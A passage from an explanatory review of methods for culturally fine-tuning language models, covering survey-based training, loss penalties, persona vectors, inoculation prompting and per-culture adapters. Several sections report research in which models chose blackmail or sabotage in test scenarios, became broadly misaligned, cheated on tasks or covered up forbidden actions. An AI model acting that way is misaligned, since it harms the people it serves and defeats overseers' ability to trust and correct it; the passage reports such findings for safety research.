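| One joint model | 65.52 | 66.47 | 66.56 | 66.63 | 67.29 |
| A separate model for each country | 66.19 | 65.75 | 66.23 | 66.44 | 66.75 |

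Joint training did better than separate training except with the smallest amount of data, but the best gain over the prompt was only about one point. Xu and colleagues suggest that the joint model learned how cultures relate to each other. It was also trained on 18 times as many examples as the average separate model, which could equally explain its lead. Training slightly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, from 79.3 to 77.9%, and barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

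The choice of examples mattered more than these averages suggest. When the researchers trained only on questions where naming the country had not changed the model's answer, the model improved for countries it already matched well, such as Canada and Britain, but became significantly worse for Asian and African countries. Those examples mostly repeated the model's default views under another country's name.

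CultureSPA trains a model on its own answers, which can strengthen a mistaken idea of a country as easily as a correct one. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by using real survey answers from many countries. CultureSPA's score also uses only the most common answer in each country, so it can't detect a loss of variety within countries.

Joint training may also help with debiasing. Rani and colleagues trained on five kinds of bias together and found that other kinds improved too, whereas the models that Paraschou and colleagues trained on gender alone guessed more often about physical appearance. Adding ordinary conversations to the data is less reliable, because it can limit bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the training data instead of removing it.

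### Dialogues in place of bare survey answers

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* describes CLCA, a method that uses invented conversations instead of survey answers. A survey answer such as "7" gives a group's opinion but not the reasons for it. GPT-4 adapted social scenes to each culture, for example by changing a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama 3.1 70B then played both characters, with a description of the culture's values in its instructions. A GPT model filtered out poor conversations, and then another step labelled each turn with the speaker's intention and any cultural expectation behind it. The researchers trained adapters for smaller models on the conversations and the labels.

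They tested the models on 44 WVS questions with 1,000 personas each from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including a control trained on conversations about mathematics. The middle column gives the average KL divergence from the human answers, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Training data | Divergence | Individual answers predicted correctly |
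|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Mathematics conversations | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Cultural dialogues only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Cultural dialogues and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |

The dialogues alone reduced the divergence by 0.031, and the mathematics conversations reduced it by 0.019. Much of the dialogues' effect may therefore have come from practice at conversation rather than from their cultural content. Combining the dialogues with the labels worked far better, which suggests that the labels helped the model learn what the dialogues had in common.

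Llama 3.1 8B improved the most of the seven models, moving closer to the human answers for all five countries. Five of the others improved less on average, and Qwen 2.5 7B became slightly worse. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved on average but became worse for Britain, where its divergence from the human answers rose by 0.037, compared with a fall of 0.117 for Germany.

The CLCA paper does not compare its method with training on survey answers, so it is unclear which causes fewer side effects. It also warns that invented characters can be caricatures. For example, one label attributes a speaker's humility to how Chinese culture expects people to treat those of higher status or age. A model that learns many such labels may apply them to every Chinese person.

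*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also moved away from survey answers, using a new set of 1,500 English prompts and responses that covers 30 areas of culture from a UNESCO classification. It reports that culturally fine-tuned models scored 4 to 6% higher on a joint measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had 18% fewer cultural failures. These are measures of overall answer quality, so they don't show whether some populations gained at the expense of others.

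### Predicting the effect of a dataset

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, looked for properties of a dataset that can be measured before training and predict its effect on a model. They computed ten measures of the text, such as vocabulary variety and sentence similarity, for 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They combined these measures into three scores per dataset, fine-tuned models from three families on the datasets, and compared the scores with the models' results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

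Many correlations were strong, but they differed between models. In Arabic, for instance, a score that mostly reflected similarity of meaning had a correlation of −0.77 with Mistral's results on one test of values. With nine datasets, a correlation stronger than 0.67 in either direction will appear by chance one time in 20, and the researchers calculated many correlations.

In a more direct test, Masoud and colleagues fine-tuned three models on subsets of about 2,000 examples from Arabic datasets, chosen for high, low or random values on each of the three scores. All three models performed better with subsets that were high on the third score, which in Arabic mostly reflects richness of vocabulary, than with random subsets. Choosing by the other two scores often made no difference or did harm, and whether high or low values worked better depended on the model. A developer with more data than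 needed can therefore reasonably prefer examples with varied wording, but should test this selection on their own model. The experiment measured average cultural performance, so it is not evidence that varied wording protects non-target groups.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

Experiments in Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) suggest that when training examples display an unwanted trait, replacing their answers works much better than deleting the examples. After its normal supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 or resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers wanted to find out which training examples caused these behaviors.

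In one experiment, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash was fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from the training data of another model, Olmo. Both habits persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from Olmo's original training data. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the answers must have caused the difference.

The researchers then picked out the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates. Deleting the same prompts, while keeping Gemini's answers to all the others, had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail when they repeated the experiment with the 540 prompts in which either model had role-played.

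Deletion leaves the model with no example of what to do in the deleted cases, so it relies on what it infers from the rest of the data. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the habit, or they may fit a persona that has it; the researchers could not tell which. They consider subliminal learning unlikely because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

Replacing answers also has limits. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly said the model was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on who wrote the answers the model learned from. A new source of answers can also introduce its own habits. Still, if a dataset of workplace advice has a political slant, the experiments suggest having the slanted answers rewritten, preferably by a different author, instead of only deleting the most obvious ones.

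### A penalty for changing other groups' answers

An ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset, but a developer can add one. Let $T$ be the target groups and $N$ the non-target groups. For group $g$, let $p_g$ be the distribution of human answers, $q_g$ the distribution of the model's answers, and $q_g^0$ the distribution before fine-tuning. A suitable loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g \in T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_g \,\|\, q_g\big) + \lambda \sum_{g \in N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_g^0 \,\|\, q_g\big)$$

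The first sum rewards a closer match with the target groups. The second penalises any change in the answers for the other groups, and the weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the model can only shift everyone's answers by the same amount $s$. The target group's answers need to rise by 2 points, and the other groups' answers should stay the same. With squared errors instead of KL divergences, the loss is $(s-2)^2 + \lambda s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 2/(1+\lambda)$.

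| $\lambda$ | Shift for everyone | Error left for the target group | Unwanted change for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

When the model can't distinguish the groups, the penalty can only divide the error between them. The penalty is much more useful when the model can distinguish them, because a shift of 2 for the target group and 0 for the rest makes both terms zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the loss doesn't favour that selective solution over a shift for everyone.

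The penalty preserves the original model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Applied to Bielik, it would have limited both the harm to the Chinese personas and the improvement for the Slovak ones. If human answers are available for a non-target group, using them in place of $q_g^0$ is better and turns the penalty into joint training. The version with $q_g^0$ is still useful for groups and subjects without survey data, because it needs only prompts and a copy of the original model. The prompts should cover subjects that the fine-tuning data leaves out, because side effects are easiest to miss there.

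A sum or average over many groups can hide a large harm to one of them. Penalising harm to the worst-affected group more heavily reduces this risk. To choose the penalty weight $\lambda$, a developer can train models at several values, discard any that exceed a fixed limit on harm to any group, and pick the remaining model that best matches the target.

### Training on the whole distribution

The first term of this loss uses all of a group's answers rather than only the most common one. To see the difference, take again a group whose answers split 50%, 30% and 20% across three options, and suppose that the model already matches those shares exactly. Let $t_k$ be the weight that the training data give to option $k$, and $q_k$ its current probability in the model. The gradient of the loss then pushes the score behind option $k$ by an amount proportional to $t_k - q_k$:

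| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares among people and in the model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Push from training on the most common answer | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Push from training on the whole distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model's answers already match the target distribution perfectly, training it on only the most common answer makes the match worse, and keeps shifting the model until it gives that answer every time. Training on the full distribution preserves the match.

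This doesn't require special software. If the dataset contains the individual answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of a group's members, the ordinary supervised loss is already

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that chose option $k$. Skobelev and colleagues came close to human variety with adapters trained on survey data, so the approach can work in practice.

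Training on the full distribution of answers needs more data than training on the most common answer, because a small sample leaves the distribution even less certain. Blending a small group's shares with those of its country reduces the noise but makes the group look more typical than it is. The loss also ignores the order of the options, so it penalizes confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree". To account for the order, developers can add to the loss the squared gaps between the predicted and actual cumulative shares, the same gaps that the Wasserstein distance measures.

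### Steering the model during training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several uses of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Software can find such a vector from a written description of the trait. Usually, the model answers questions once when told to show the trait and once when told to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

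A developer can use the vector to screen the data before training. If the training answers lie much further along the vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts, fine-tuning will probably strengthen the trait. This works only for traits that someone has thought to describe. That may be why Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could not identify the more damaging false data with the eight vectors they tried.

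The vector can also prevent a trait from developing. The developer adds it to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, which seems perverse because it makes the model show more of the trait during training. But suppose that fitting the data requires activations to move 2 units along the vector. If the developer adds $\alpha$ units artificially, the weights have to supply only

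$$w = 2 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the weights do not need to change in that direction, and the trait is absent once the developer removes the vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three quarters of the shift remains. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights learn a shift of −1, which overcorrects. A real model has many layers and can fit the data in other ways, so finding the right strength takes several training runs. The method also requires access to the activations, which companies that offer fine-tuning as an online service don't usually provide.

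Subtracting the vector after training is simpler, but it only counteracts the side effect and leaves the changed weights in place. Either method can also interfere with behaviour the developer wants to keep, as happened when Nadaf removed a whole set of directions during training.

### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea but doesn't require access to activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and left it out when they used the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals.

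The instruction makes the model assign a higher probability to the unwanted part of an answer. If the model would give a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, the loss for that answer falls from 4.61 to 0.22 before any training. Training then pushes the model only weakly toward speaking Spanish in general. The persona explanation leads to the same prediction, as it did for the security-course requests.

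Tan and colleagues also tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors didn't work, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

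Small differences in wording also mattered, which makes a good prompt hard to guess. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the more strongly a prompt brings out the trait in the original model, the better it tends to work as an inoculation, so a developer can compare many prompts before training. Some traits are hard to bring out with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general malice often failed, possibly because the original model refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The paper proposes using an adapter instead of a prompt.

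The most serious drawback is that inoculation may only hide the trait. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could easily bring it back. A model inoculated while learning to write insecure code became misaligned when told "You write insecure code", and even when told "You write secure code". In rare cases, inoculated models also gave misaligned answers without any such instruction. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts. Tests of an inoculated model should therefore include prompts that resemble both the training data and the inoculation.

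Inoculation can also affect traits it does not target. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals, although this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model. For a cultural fine-tune, the developer would first have to identify the unwanted trait. If tests suggest that a model has learned to give high numbers, the training prompts could say that it tends to give them. This use is untested, and the instruction might also prevent the model from learning high answers that the target group does give.

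### A separate adapter for each culture

The remedies so far are meant to make one set of weights suit every group. A developer can instead freeze the original model, train an adapter for each culture and load the right one. Training the American adapter then can't change the answers for Chinese people, because the model uses a different adapter for them or none at all.

Activating an adapter only for the groups it was meant for could help. Bielik's adapter raised the average distance over all 63 personas by 0.013, but would have lowered it by 0.005 if it had been active only for its five intended American groups. Adapters take up little space, but each needs its own tests for bias, general behavior and lost knowledge, and small populations provide little training data. In CultureSPA's comparison, separate models also scored slightly lower than a joint one for most of the data sizes tested.

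Choosing the adapter is easy in a simulated survey, where the researcher specifies each persona. In a chatbot, the software has to guess from the user's language, location or account settings. Spanish does not distinguish Mexicans from Argentines, and a location does not distinguish residents from visitors. Mistakes can cancel the benefit. Bielik's adapter improved the match by 0.058 for its targets and worsened it by 0.077 for Chinese personas. If everyone who received it belonged to one of those two populations, it would help on average only when the share of correct choices, $c$, satisfied

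$$0.058\,c > 0.077\,(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c > 0.57$$

A user's nationality, even when guessed correctly, may not predict their opinions. Many people reject their country's most common view, and subgroups often disagree, as they did in Singapore. An adapter that gives everyone from a country the majority's opinions stereotypes them, and could also keep them from seeing views that are common elsewhere. It is safer to let users choose the adapter, and to use it for local norms and background knowledge rather than to guess what users believe.

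### When it helps for training to spread

When a model is trained to behave well on some subjects, it can be useful for the effects to spread to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice, than a model trained with the same amount of computing but without these data.

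The improvement also spread to other subjects, much as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone improved results on non-health tests, including tests of whether the model cheats on tasks. Training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. After further fine-tuning on inaccurate medical advice, its performance on non-health tests fell far less than a comparison model's. However, the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

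In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated what makes good behaviour generalise. They studied older Claude models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios that tempted them to. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate of bad choices only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

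A very different dataset consisted of conversations in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The model made bad choices about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

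In the same experiments, training on scenarios like the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A developer who trains directly on BBQ or WVS questions risks hiding a problem in the same way, because the test score is then no longer evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Training a model before fine-tuning may affect how broadly it generalizes from the fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to hold, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer could use such documents to explain the purpose of a fine-tune, for instance that the answers in its data describe what Americans believe and not what is true of everyone.

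However, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's interpretability work, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also points to recent cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

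The two positions are compatible, because a model can improve on most evaluations and still behave badly in situations that none of them cover. The successful experiments also used carefully written and varied data, which an ordinary fine-tune may lack. Someone correcting a bias is safer assuming that an improvement extends only as far as tests have confirmed, and watching for harm that spreads further.

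Fine-tuned traits should spread beyond the training data only if they suit every group. A model that learns from hiring examples to judge people on relevant evidence should do the same in housing and lending, and in other countries. But if it learns that religion matters a great deal to elderly Americans and applies this to elderly Chinese people, its answers for them become less accurate.
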